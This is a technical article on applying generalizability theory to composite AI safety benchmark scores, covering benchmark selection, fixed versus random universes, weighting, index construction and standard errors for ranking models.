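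*Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials* (Cornfield and Tukey, 1956) had given a more modest defence nine years before Loevinger wrote. It derives the formulas for expected mean squares using assumptions only about how the investigator selected the conditions, not about how the things under study behave. To show what such formulas can and can't establish, Cornfield and Tukey give the example of a geneticist who experiments on one race of one species of fruit fly. The statistics cover only that race, but the geneticist will usually, and often wisely, extend the conclusion to the whole species or to other insects. Cornfield and Tukey compare this to crossing a river by way of an island. Statistics provides the bridge to the island, and knowledge of the subject has to provide the bridge from there to the far bank.

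On this view, G has to justify only part of the inference. For a safety suite, it describes generalization to benchmarks selected in the same way. Extending the result to benchmarks that are merely similar requires a judgement about AI safety, which more data will not strengthen.

An investigator can choose how much of a generalization rests on statistics and how much on judgement. Five benchmarks of blunt harmful requests would probably have a high generalizability coefficient (G), but a claim about safety in general would then rest almost entirely on judgement. A suite drawn from many hazards and formats would have a lower G but leave much less to judgement. Cornfield and Tukey thought this tradeoff often worthwhile, particularly when knowledge of the subject is poor. Knowledge of AI safety is poor, so a varied suite with a low G can be more useful than a uniform one with a high G.

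A reader commenting on *Two spans of the bridge of inference* (2024), a blog post that reprints the passage, describes how some psychologists avoid the second step. They draw broad conclusions from a small experiment, then emphasize how narrow its conditions were when it fails to replicate. A developer can do the same by publishing a "safety score" and then, when another suite ranks the models differently, saying that the score covered only five benchmarks. The commenter suggests listing the assumptions that a generalization needs instead of asking whether the result generalizes.

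### How selection changes G

Most suites try to cover several kinds of hazard, as HELM Safety does with its six categories, and this usually makes G too low. Suppose there are four kinds of hazard, and two benchmarks correlate at 0.6 if they cover the same kind and at 0.1 if they don't. A suite with one benchmark of each kind has an average correlation of 0.1, so the Spearman–Brown formula gives a G of 0.31. If a second team covers the same four hazards with four other benchmarks, 16 pairs link the two suites. Four of them correlate at 0.6 and 12 at 0.1, which adds up to 3.6. The variance of each suite's total is 4 + 12 × 0.1 = 5.2, so the two composites correlate at 3.6/5.2, or 0.69.

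G is lower than that because it treats the hazards as a random sample, when both teams deliberately covered the same four. If the second team had covered four new hazards, the correlation would have been 1.6/5.2, which is 0.31 again. So the projection is right if there are a great many hazards, but too low if there is a short, agreed list.

Even careful researchers have to choose benchmarks that are public and easy to run. For their comparison of 56 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues left out any that needed human graders, lacked a public and suitably licensed dataset, went beyond a single turn of conversation, or had items that were not in English or Latin characters. These limits are sensible for a study that has to run 53 models, but they make the remaining benchmarks more alike in form, and benchmarks with the same scoring format tend to rank models alike whatever they are meant to measure.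 The resulting G is probably too high for a claim that includes long conversations or human judgement. If the benchmarks that are easy to run are also very short, their item error lowers G slightly.

The available pool is already uniform. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and coded how each one works:

| Feature | Benchmarks (of 210) | Share |
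|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed, predefined set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only risks specified in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass/fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated, single-turn exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Grounds its definitions in an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Yu and colleagues coded these features by hand and describe the counts as indicative. Still, a team that picks the easiest benchmarks to download will mostly get fixed sets of single prompts scored by pass rate.

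A developer may report the benchmarks on which its own model does well, and this selection can make an unreliable suite look reliable. Suppose five models are equally safe and a large pool of benchmarks is unrelated, with normally distributed scores. The true G is zero. If the developer of model A keeps only the benchmarks on which A comes first, about a fifth of the pool, A scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean of the five models, and the other four score 0.29 below it. The selected benchmarks then correlate with each other at about 0.42, and a suite of four has a G of about 0.75. The published scores would not reveal the selection, because A ranks first on every benchmark reported.

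Dropping an awkward benchmark works in the same direction, like the rise in G from 0.25 to 0.58 when Gringras left out sycophancy.

Yu and colleagues note that models trained on ever more of the internet may already have seen a benchmark's test items. The effect on G depends on how many benchmarks this affects. With the approximate variances from *Safety Under Scaffolding*, G is 0.25. Suppose earlier exposure raised the scores of half the models in a large group by 10 points. If it did so on all four benchmarks, the gain would look like a consistent difference in safety, and G would rise to about 0.61. If it did so on only one, the gain would look like disagreement between benchmarks, and G would fall slightly, to 0.24.

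The first case is more worrying because the popular public benchmarks have probably leaked into training data together. Such leakage also directly violates exchangeability. The old benchmarks may agree with each other because they leaked, but a benchmark published next month cannot have been in last year's training data.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a safety benchmark. Li and colleagues cataloged 40 for agents and excluded BBQ, one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, because it tests text and involves no actions. They also placed R-Judge outside their core 40 because it tests whether a model can evaluate an agent, not how the model behaves as one. Other researchers have used R-Judge as an ordinary safety benchmark.

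The error here has no direction, because G has no true value until someone defines the universe. Lee and Harris write that there is no universally correct definition of a replication, and that a coefficient can be too high or too low if its sources of error differ from the ones the investigator had in mind. In Brennan's view, disagreement about the universe is harmless in principle, since each investigator can define one. In practice, if a composite is labeled "safety" and has no stated universe, readers can't tell whether its G is relevant to their question.

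### Three near-copies and one other benchmark

Benchmarks that share prompts, scoring rules or just a narrow aim are near-copies, and they make G too high. Suppose a suite has four benchmarks with the same spread of scores. Three measure refusal and correlate with each other at 0.89, the value reported for HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The fourth measures something else and has zero correlation with the others.

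There are six pairs, three at 0.89 and three at zero, so the average correlation is 2.67/6 = 0.445. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives

$$G_4 = \frac{4 \times 0.445}{1 + 3 \times 0.445} = 0.76 \qquad\qquad G_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.445}{1 + 4 \times 0.445} = 0.80$$

A team with a target of 0.8 would conclude that it needs just one more benchmark. What happens next depends on which one it adds:

| Fifth benchmark | Average correlation | G with five |
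|---|---|---|
| As the projection assumes | 0.445 | 0.80 |
| Another refusal benchmark | 0.534 | 0.85 |
| A new kind, unrelated to the other four | 0.267 | 0.65 |

The estimate falls with each new kind of benchmark added, to 0.57 with six benchmarks and 0.39 with ten. The composite would appear less reliable as its coverage improved, and the team might well go back to refusal benchmarks.

The projection fails because 0.445 describes none of the pairs. It is an average of "almost identical" and "unrelated", and the mixture depends entirely on the team's decision to include three refusal benchmarks. The practical consequence shows up when a second team builds its own suite of four. In the next table, each of the second team's other benchmarks is of a new kind, unrelated to all the rest:

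| Refusal benchmarks in the second suite | Correlation between the two composites |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.00 |

The estimate of 0.76 is roughly right if half or slightly more of the second suite tests refusal. If the second team includes no refusal benchmarks, the two "safety scores" have nothing in common.

Averaging the three refusal benchmarks into one score first exposes the problem. The suite then consists of two scores with zero correlation, so G is zero, and the projected G stays at zero however many kinds of benchmark are added. An estimate from only two kinds would be very uncertain, but it would at least measure what the team wanted to know, whether different kinds of safety benchmark agree.

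A random draw can also contain clusters like this, so they don't prove that a suite was hand-picked. Suppose a catalogue of 40 benchmarks has ten unrelated kinds, with four benchmarks of each kind that all correlate at 0.89 with one another. Fewer than 2 percent of random suites of four would include three benchmarks of one kind and one of another. Most would include four different kinds and have a G near zero. Random sampling offers protection because the estimated model component would be right on average over many draws. A team that selects three refusal benchmarks on purpose loses this protection, because its suite contains the cluster every time.

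### Checking a suite

The simplest check is to leave out one benchmark at a time and recalculate G. In the four-benchmark example, dropping the odd one out raises G to 0.96, and dropping any one of the refusal benchmarks lowers it to 0.56. If all the pairs correlated at 0.445, G would be about 0.71 whichever benchmark was dropped.

Observed correlations between benchmarks vary by chance even in an exchangeable suite, so the analyst has to know how much variation to expect. If the true correlation is 0.445, scores are normal and the models are unrelated, 95 percent of observed correlations between two benchmarks fall between −0.72 and 0.95 with five models. Both 0.89 and zero are inside that range, so a study of five models couldn't distinguish this suite from an exchangeable one. With 53 models, the range is 0.20 to 0.64, which excludes both values, so the difference would be clear.

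A second check uses what the team knew about the benchmarks in advance. The analyst groups them by hazard, compares the average correlation within groups with the average between groups, and then does the same for scoring format. If the benchmarks are exchangeable, these labels carry no information, so shuffling them at random should fairly often produce a difference as large as the real one. The test needs a reasonably large suite. Eight benchmarks can be split into two groups of four in only 35 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03. Four benchmarks can be split into groups of three and one in only four ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.25, which is too high for the test to be useful.

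If the hazards do matter, the analyst can add them to the score equation as a facet, with benchmarks nested in hazards. For $n_h$ hazards with $n_b$ benchmarks each, and one scaffold, the ranking error becomes

$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{mh}}{n_h} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mb:h,e}}{n_h n_b}$$

The first term is disagreement between hazards, and the second is disagreement between benchmarks for the same hazard. With the correlations of 0.6 and 0.1 from the earlier example, the components are 0.1 for models, 0.5 for model × hazard and 0.4 for the rest. A suite covering only four hazards can't exceed a G of 0.44 for a claim about hazards in general, even with hundreds of benchmarks per hazard. A suite with only one benchmark per hazard can't separate the two terms, which is a good reason to include at least two benchmarks for some hazards.

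Neither check shows how the suite compares with benchmarks outside it. That comparison requires a catalogue of benchmarks and a set of models scored on every benchmark in it. The analyst draws two suites at random with no benchmark in common, builds a composite from each in the usual way, and correlates the two composites across models. After a thousand repetitions, the average correlation directly estimates G for a suite of that size. Random drawing makes the benchmarks exchangeable by design, so the analyst doesn't have to argue that they are. The spread of the correlations shows how much two equally defensible composites can differ, but it is not a standard error, because the repetitions reuse the same benchmarks and models.

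An analyst can test a hand-picked suite the same way, by correlating its composite with those of random suites drawn from the rest of the catalogue. In the imaginary catalogue of ten kinds, two random suites of four correlate at roughly 0.2. The suite with three refusal benchmarks and one other correlates at only about 0.1 with random suites from the remaining 36, although the G estimated from its own data was 0.76. A gap that large would be strong evidence that the benchmarks inside the suite are not exchangeable with those outside.

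Desai and colleagues have the data to run this check on safety benchmarks, but they compared individual benchmarks, not composites. Their released scores include results on 39 safety benchmarks, so anyone could compare disjoint suites of up to 19 benchmarks each after deciding whether a high or low score counts as safe on each one. Li and colleagues chose not to combine the scores from their four agent benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.10 among eight benchmarks. As a rough estimate from the Spearman–Brown formula, two composites of four such benchmarks each would correlate at about 0.3.

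A random sample of benchmarks can only be as representative as the catalogue it is drawn from. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test predefined risks and another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate. Only seven do anything else, such as testing how models perform on unfamiliar data or looking for behaviour that nobody had predicted. Five benchmarks drawn at random from this pool would include none of those seven about 84 percent of the time.

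Random draws also weight each hazard by how many benchmarks cover it, which may have little to do with how often it comes up. In the figures Yu and colleagues take from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content accounts for about 5.9 percent of queries and self-harm for 0.05 percent. A team could instead draw benchmarks in proportion to how often each hazard comes up or how severe it is, and each choice would define a different universe with its own G.

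## Reliability when the benchmarks are fixed

Some people care only about the benchmarks in their suite. For example, a company might adopt a policy that names three hazards and one test for each. Disagreement between those tests is then part of what the composite measures, and adding a fourth test would change what is measured rather than measure the same thing more precisely. Most of the remaining error comes from the items, so the company needs to know how many items each benchmark should have.

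### One universe score per benchmark

In *multivariate generalizability theory*, each model has a separate universe score on each benchmark, which is its average score over all the items the benchmark could have contained. Lee and Harris trace the approach to stratified alpha, a 1965 formula for tests with several content categories, and credit a 1972 book by Cronbach and three co-authors with the first full treatment.

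For three benchmarks, the universe scores have the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma^2_1 & \sigma_{12} & \sigma_{13} \\ \sigma_{12} & \sigma^2_2 & \sigma_{23} \\ \sigma_{13} & \sigma_{23} & \sigma^2_3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries on the diagonal measure how much models differ on each benchmark. The others are the covariances between benchmarks.

The composite is a weighted sum, $Z = \sum_b w_b X_b$, with weights that the analyst chooses. Its universe-score variance and relative error variance are

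$$\sigma^2(\tau_Z) = \sum_b w_b^2\,\sigma^2_b + 2\sum_{b<c} w_b w_c\,\sigma_{bc} \qquad\qquad \sigma^2(\delta_Z) = \sum_b w_b^2\,\frac{\sigma^2_{e(b)}}{n_{i(b)}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{e(b)}$ is the variance of a single answer on benchmark *b* due to the model × item interaction and chance, and $n_{i(b)}$ is the number of items. Reliability is $\sigma^2(\tau_Z)$ divided by the sum of the two variances, as before.

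The matrix is fairly easy to estimate. Two benchmarks share no items, so their item errors are independent, and the ordinary covariance between their scores is an unbiased estimate of $\sigma_{bc}$. Each benchmark's score variance includes item error, which the analyst has to subtract. When scores are compared with a pass mark, the error also includes differences in item difficulty, but not differences in difficulty between benchmarks, because every repetition would use the same benchmarks.

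Judges complicate this, because a suite may use them for some benchmarks but not others. Lee and Harris describe an extension for exams that mix multiple-choice questions with essays, in which each part has its own sources of error. If the same judges grade several benchmarks, a judge that favours one model will probably favour it on all of them. The errors are then correlated, so the error variance needs covariance terms like those in the universe-score variance. Leaving them out usually makes the reliability estimate too high.

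### The same scores with a reliability of 0.95 and 0

Take three equally weighted benchmarks. Each has a universe variance of 0.01 and an item error variance of 0.0005. Their correlations are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, so the covariances are 0.005, −0.005 and 0. With the benchmarks fixed,

$$\sigma^2(\tau_Z) = \frac{3(0.01) + 2(0.005 - 0.005 + 0)}{9} = 0.00333 \qquad \sigma^2(\delta_Z) = \frac{3(0.0005)}{9} = 0.00017$$

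and the reliability is 0.00333/0.00350 = 0.95.

With the benchmarks random, the universe-score variance is the average covariance between pairs of benchmarks. That is (0.005 − 0.005 + 0)/3 = 0, so G is 0. The observed composite has the same variance in both cases, and only its division into universe score and error changes:

| | Benchmarks fixed | Benchmarks random |
|---|---|---|
| Universe-score variance | 0.00333 | 0 |
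| Error from the choice of benchmarks | 0 | 0.00333 |
| Error from items | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |
| Standard error of the composite | 1.3 points | 5.9 points |
| Reliability | 0.95 | 0 |

Both figures are right, but they apply to different claims. The 0.95 supports the claim that the models would finish in nearly the same order if someone retested them on new items from the same three benchmarks. The 0 means that, in these data, a model that does well on one benchmark is no more likely to do well on another, so the composite doesn't predict how the models would rank on three other benchmarks from the same universe. A company whose policy covers exactly these three tests can use the 0.95, but a journalist who calls the composite a "safety score" is assuming that it generalizes to other benchmarks, and G for that claim is 0.

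The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* makes the same point about treating its panel of judges as fixed, and calls the resulting higher coefficients "legitimate only for the narrower claim".

An analyst can also get the higher number by accident. Suppose each of the three benchmarks has 280 items. Coefficient alpha is 0.95 when calculated from all 840 items as if they formed one test, but 0 when calculated from the three benchmark averages. *On the Inappropriateness of Using Items to Calculate Total Scale Score Reliability* documents this pattern in psychological questionnaires with several subscales, where reliability is often higher when calculated from items than from subscales. Anyone reporting alpha for a safety suite should therefore state whether it was calculated from items or benchmark averages.

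Real suites show a similar gap. For the six models in HELM Safety's October 2025 results, G is about 0.37 if the five benchmarks are random and about 0.99 if they are fixed. The sampling of items gives the composite a standard error of only about 0.6 points, while the composites have a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Having only six models matters less than usual here. Even if the true variance between models were at the low end of its 95 percent interval, the reliability with fixed benchmarks would be about 0.97. (This leaves out error from the choice of judges.)

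If the four benchmarks in *Safety Under Scaffolding* are treated as fixed and the scaffolds as random, the approximate variance components give a reliability of about 0.88, compared with 0.25 when the benchmarks are also random. With one scaffold instead of four, reliability would be about 0.64. A company that has settled on those four benchmarks would therefore gain more from testing additional scaffolds than from adding items.

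### How many items each benchmark needs

When benchmarks are random, adding items soon stops helping. When they are fixed and items are the only source of error, reliability can get as close to 1 as the budget allows. In the three-benchmark example, an item error of 0.0005 corresponds to 280 items if a single answer has an item variance of 0.14. Other targets need these lengths:

| Target reliability | Items in each benchmark |
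|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33 |
| 0.8 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 126 |
| 0.95 | 266 |
| 0.99 | 1,386 |

For a given total number of items, the error is smallest when each benchmark's share is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of a single answer. The gain over an equal split is often modest. If one of the three benchmarks has half the weight, giving it half of the 840 items reduces the error variance by 11 percent.

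The standard deviation of a benchmark's answer scores can affect the composite's item error more than the benchmark's weight does. HarmBench contributes more than half of the item error in the HELM Safety composite because many of its scores are far from both 0 and 1. BBQ contributes almost none, so adding to its 58,492 items would barely reduce that error.

### A finite list of benchmarks

The universe can also be larger than the suite but still limited. A standards body might publish a list of 20 approved benchmarks, and a laboratory might have time for only four. A model's universe score is then its average over all 20. If the list has *N* benchmarks and the laboratory draws $n_b$ of them at random,

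$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mb}/N}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mb}/n_b + \sigma^2_e/n_b}$$

where $\sigma^2_e$ is the item error in one benchmark's score. The error from the choice of benchmarks is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{n_b}\left(1 - \frac{n_b}{N}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the *finite-population correction*, which survey statisticians use when a sample includes a large share of the population. It is almost 1 for four benchmarks from a list of a thousand, and 0 if the laboratory runs the whole list. The correction does not apply to item error, because the items are still a sample of those the benchmark could have contained.

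The next table uses variances of 0.0007 for models and 0.0069 for model × benchmark, about the size that the data from *Safety Under Scaffolding* imply, and an item error of 0.0005:

| Benchmarks on the list | G for a suite of four | Benchmarks needed for G = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 13 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 19 |
| 102 | 0.30 | 29 |
| No limit | 0.27 | 43 |

A laboratory generalizing only to the 102 safety benchmarks that the HELM team counted in 2024 would need 29 of them, compared with 43 for an unlimited universe. The correction greatly reduces the number needed when the list is short, but four or five benchmarks are still too few for a list of 20.

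The formula assumes the benchmarks were drawn at random, so it doesn't apply to a hand-picked suite. Someone also has to set the list before seeing the results, since removing benchmarks from it raises G without changing the scores.

### Fixed hazards with several benchmarks each

A team may care about particular hazards without caring which benchmarks represent them. Hazards are then fixed, and benchmarks are random within each hazard. The team averages the benchmarks for each hazard and combines the averages with weights $w_h$. The covariance matrix now has one row per hazard. Each hazard's universe variance is the average covariance between its own benchmarks, and the error variance is

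$$\sigma^2(\delta_Z) = \sum_h w_h^2\,\frac{\sigma^2_{mb:h,e}}{n_{b(h)}}$$

with $n_{b(h)}$ benchmarks for hazard *h*. For the previous section's example of four hazards, equally weighted and with correlations of 0.6 within a hazard and 0.1 between hazards, the results are:

| Benchmarks per hazard | Total benchmarks | Reliability, hazards fixed | G, hazards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
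| 2 | 8 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Eight benchmarks are enough for a reliability of 0.8 on these four hazards, but no number of benchmarks on the same four would give that reliability for a claim about hazards in general.

This design requires at least two benchmarks for every hazard, because the 0.69 in the first row depends on knowing the correlation of 0.6, which can't be estimated from one benchmark per hazard. With two benchmarks per hazard, each hazard's universe variance is estimated from a single pair, so an analyst with few models may do better to assume the variance is the same for every hazard and average the estimates.

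The assumed correlation of 0.6 may be too high. Desai and colleagues found many correlations near zero between safety benchmarks they had assigned to the same concept. If the correlation within a hazard were 0.2, a reliability of 0.8 would require seven benchmarks per hazard, or 28 in total. If the benchmarks correlate weakly because they use different but reasonable definitions of the hazard, the team should consider splitting the hazard in two before adding more benchmarks.

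### Indices defined by their parts

The Apgar score is a well-known medical precedent for averaging the benchmarks in a fixed suite even if they are uncorrelated. The American physician Virginia Apgar proposed it in 1952 as a quick way to assess newborn babies. The examiner gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing effort, muscle tone, reflexes and colour, then adds them up. According to *The Apgar Score and Infant Mortality*, a total of 7 or more suggests that the baby's condition is good to excellent.

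Blotenberg, Schang and Boywitt (2022), in *Should indicators be correlated?*, use the Apgar score as an example of a *formative* measure, one that combines several features of interest. The score is equally useful whether or not its five parts are correlated. In a *reflective* measure, one underlying property causes all the results, as general intelligence is supposed to cause performance on tests of reasoning and memory. Low correlations are a bad sign in a reflective measure because they suggest the tests don't share a cause. The psychologist David Streiner makes the same distinction in *Being Inconsistent About Consistency*, where he calls reflective measures scales and formative ones indexes.

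The distinction corresponds closely to the one between random and fixed benchmarks. *Formative and Reflective Models* describes indicators as exchangeable in a reflective measure and "definitional" in a formative one. It also gives an example in which statistics alone could mislead. In 1979 Perline, Wainer and Wright analysed nine yes-or-no facts about 490 people as a measure of the "ability" to complete parole. The facts included whether they had finished high school and whether they planned to live with a spouse or children after release. Overall, the data appeared to fit a model with a single underlying ability, even though a diploma and a plan to live with one's family are hardly effects of the same ability.

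A safety index of this kind makes sense because people want a model to refuse to help with weapons, protect private information and avoid social bias, and each of these matters even if it is unrelated to the others. An index can also reward two behaviours that conflict. Benchmarks of refusal and over-refusal correlate at about −0.7, so if they are treated as random draws from a wider set, the estimated variance component for models is negative. If they are treated as fixed, with the universe variance and item error from the three-benchmark example, their plain mean has a reliability of 0.86, and the analyst doesn't have to reverse either score.

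An analyst building an index should choose benchmarks for coverage and not drop one because it correlates poorly with the rest. Blotenberg and colleagues describe an asthma questionnaire that researchers assembled twice, choosing questions first by patients' opinions and then by statistical properties. The two versions shared twenty questions, but the statistical method left out several that mattered a great deal to patients.

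The usual statistics still apply within a benchmark. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) recommend inspecting items that correlate negatively with the others, since many have wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording. On nine benchmarks, up to 84 percent of the 50 most suspicious items were faulty.

Every model has to be tested on every benchmark in the index. Until 2021, a US government agency could base its hospital star ratings on different measures for different hospitals, and hospitals that reported more measures were less likely to get five stars. Blotenberg and colleagues argue that such comparisons would be fair only if every measure reflected the same underlying quality. The same problem would arise if a developer left out one benchmark and averaged the rest.

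*Knowledge, risk perception and household practices related to indoor chemical pollution*, a study in the United Arab Emirates, reports an alpha of only 0.258 for its index of safe household practices. It doesn't treat alpha as a test of validity, because the practices are not interchangeable, but it still recommends caution and reports protective and pollution-causing practices separately. A safety composite with a low G could be reported in the same way.

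### The weights become value judgements

If benchmarks all measure one thing, changing their weights makes little difference to the ranking, but in an index the weights determine what the total means. Suppose two teams use the three benchmarks from the earlier example, and both give benchmark 1 a weight of 0.2. One team gives 0.6 to benchmark 2 and 0.2 to benchmark 3, and the other swaps those two weights. Their composites have reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.94, but their universe scores correlate at only 0.65. More items would not raise that correlation, because the teams disagree about which hazard matters more.

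Equal weights still require a judgment about how much each benchmark should influence the composite. Each benchmark in HELM Safety has a weight of 20 percent, but for the six models HarmBench accounts for about 82 percent of the variance in the composite because its scores are widely spread. That figure counts HarmBench's own variance and half of what it shares with the other four benchmarks. Rescaling all five benchmarks to the same spread would equalize their influence on the ranking, but a gap of 0.04 on XSTest would then count about as much as a gap of 0.6 on HarmBench. Deciding whether to rescale therefore requires judging whether those gaps are equally serious.

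Apgar weighted the five parts of her score equally for convenience. *Neonatal assessment in the delivery room* notes that the parts are not equally important, but that Apgar wanted a score staff could determine easily without interfering with the baby's care. A safety team has no such time pressure, so convenience doesn't justify equal weights in a composite safety score.

*Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, a philosophy paper, considers the objection that such composites are arbitrary and have no stable meaning. For instance, two studies might both combine income, education and occupation into "socioeconomic status". If one chooses weights that best predict life expectancy and the other chooses weights that best predict happiness, they will have different measures with the same name. The paper proposes stating the composite's purpose explicitly. Biologists could measure how well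 adapted an animal is by weighting its night vision, camouflage and other traits according to how well they predict survival. A different purpose, such as predicting reproduction, would justify different weights.

A safety index could likewise weight benchmarks by how well they predict a specified kind of harm. This would require data linking benchmark scores to harm after release. Someone would still have to make a value judgement about how to compare, say, a privacy breach with help for a fraudster.

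Saisana and Tarantola (2002) warn that the choice of indicators and weights in a composite indicator for public policy could be "the target of political challenge". They recommend making these judgements transparent and testing how much the results depend on them. A team can run this test on a safety index by recalculating the ranking under every set of weights that its critics consider reasonable. If two models change places, the team should report that their order depends on the weights.

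### What a high index can hide

A weighted mean lets good results offset bad ones. A model that scores 0.99 on four hazards and 0.50 on a fifth has a mean of 0.892, slightly higher than that of a model that scores 0.89 on all five. The arithmetic of the Apgar score likewise allows a baby to get no points for breathing and still total 8 out of 10.

*Overall scores as an alternative to global ratings in patient experience surveys* compares four ways to calculate an overall score for nursing homes. Seven quality indicators correlated above 0.7 with every version of the score, but the quality of cleaning correlated below 0.4. A family that chose a home by its overall score would therefore have learned little about how clean it was, and the choice of method made little difference.

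Changes in an index are ambiguous too. Total cholesterol combines two types with different effects on heart disease, so a rise in the total doesn't show whether the risk has gone up. If a model's index rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the model may have become harder to misuse, or it may only have stopped refusing harmless questions.

An index also gives no evidence about hazards it leaves out. Health researchers have long used a few "tracer" conditions to judge a hospital's overall quality of care. Blotenberg and colleagues object that this works only if a single cause determines the quality of care for all conditions, and that a hospital might concentrate on the tracers and neglect everything else. Truong and Koyejo similarly warn that if regulators adopt an AI safety benchmark, developers may learn to score well on its items without dealing with other risks. They add that a safety test consisting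 only of hostile prompts in English would miss attacks in other languages and manipulation over several turns of conversation.

High reliability with fixed benchmarks doesn't weaken these objections. An analyst can't infer anything about an untested hazard from the scores alone without evidence that results on different hazards tend to agree, and there is no such evidence in the three-benchmark example.

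### Profile, minimum or weighted mean

A team with a fixed suite can publish a weighted mean, the lowest score, or a *profile*, which lists every score separately. A geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores) is a compromise between the mean and the minimum. *Quality of maternal obstetric and neonatal care in low-income countries* uses one as an alternative to its main index so that high scores compensate less for low ones. For the HELM Safety results from October 2025, the three single-number summaries are:

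| Model | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Lowest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | BBQ and XSTest |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 | HarmBench |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.65 | HarmBench |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.66 | HarmBench |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.47 | HarmBench |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.40 | HarmBench |

The minimum makes the weak results of the last four models obvious, while the geometric mean barely differs from the ordinary mean. But the minimum nearly duplicates the HarmBench column, because HarmBench is the hardest benchmark in the suite. A minimum makes sense only if a given score is about equally bad on every benchmark, which a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't guarantee. The team would first have to decide, for example, what rate of refusing harmless questions is as bad as complying with one in ten requests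 for help with a chemical weapon.

The observed minimum is also biased downward, because the lowest score tends to be one with a negative error. With three benchmarks that each have an item error variance of 0.0005 (a standard error of about 2.2 points), a model with a universe score of 0.89 on all three will have an average observed minimum of about 0.87. A model with universe scores of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.98 will have an average observed minimum of 0.88, so it will usually look better even though its true minimum is lower. With ten benchmarks instead of three, the first model's observed minimum would be about 3.4 points too low on average. Adding items to each benchmark reduces this bias.

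A profile avoids both weights and compensation, and Saisana and Tarantola recommend presenting the separate indicators alongside any composite. But a profile often doesn't rank the models. It does rank GPT-5 above Grok-4, because GPT-5 scores higher on four of the five HELM Safety benchmarks and ties on XSTest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each lead on some benchmarks, so any overall order between them depends on the weights.

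Readers can also mistake noise in a profile for a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. With a universe-score variance of 0.01 and an item-error variance of 0.0005, each benchmark score has a reliability of 0.95, as does the difference between two uncorrelated benchmarks. If the two universe scores correlate at 0.95, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.50, so half of the observed variance in models' relative strengths is item error. Averaging such highly correlated benchmarks loses little information. A profile is more informative and more reliable when its benchmarks are less correlated.

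## Using a composite to rank models or set a pass mark

People usually look up a composite safety score to make a decision, such as which of two models to deploy. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a composite of five evaluations to help users and decision-makers choose between models. G and Φ are ratios, so they don't settle such choices directly. The standard error is more useful here because it is in the same units as the scores.

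### The standard error of a composite and of a difference

The standard error of a composite is the standard deviation of its error, or roughly how far a model's score tends to be from its universe score. Lee and Harris give the usual formula, in which $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the composite scores across models. The second version follows from the definition of G:

$$\sigma(\delta) = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-G} = \sigma_m\sqrt{\frac{1-G}{G}}$$

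In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the model variance is about 0.00069, so the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. With a G of 0.251, the standard error is 2.6 × √(0.749/0.251), or about 4.5 points. Gringras doesn't publish this standard error or the figures derived from it below; they are calculated here.

The difference between two models' scores includes the error in each score. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 4.5, or 6.4 points. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 13 points. The universe scores of two randomly chosen models would differ by only about 3 points on average.

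Of the ten pairs of models in the study, only the highest and lowest scorers, Opus (80.5 percent safe answers) and DeepSeek (66.8 percent), differ by more than the margin. Even if all five models were equally safe, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would exceed the margin more than a quarter of the time. Requiring a gap of about 17.5 points would reduce that chance to 5 percent.

The interval for G, from 0.000 to 0.879, makes the margin uncertain too. If we keep the observed spread of the composites, the margin is 14.5 points at the lower end of the interval and 5 at the upper. But much of the uncertainty in G is about how much the models differ, which doesn't affect the error. Estimating the margin directly from the error variance gives a range of about 9 to 20 points, if errors follow a normal distribution. A lead of 3 or 4 points therefore means very little, whatever the exact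 value of G.

A lead smaller than the margin can still be useful. The best estimate of a model's universe score is the average of all the models plus a share G of the distance between that average and the model's composite. With a G of 0.251, Opus's lead of 13.7 points over DeepSeek shrinks to an estimated 3.4 points, and there is about an 86 percent chance that Opus is the safer of the two. Someone who has to choose between them with no other information should pick Opus. But the expected benefit is small. Choosing the top scorer from five models would gain about 1.5 points of universe score over choosing at random, compared with 3.1 points if the composite had no error.

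### Comparing one pair of models

An analyst can also calculate a standard error for the difference between two particular models without estimating G. The analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on each benchmark, takes the standard deviation of these differences, and divides it by the square root of the number of benchmarks.

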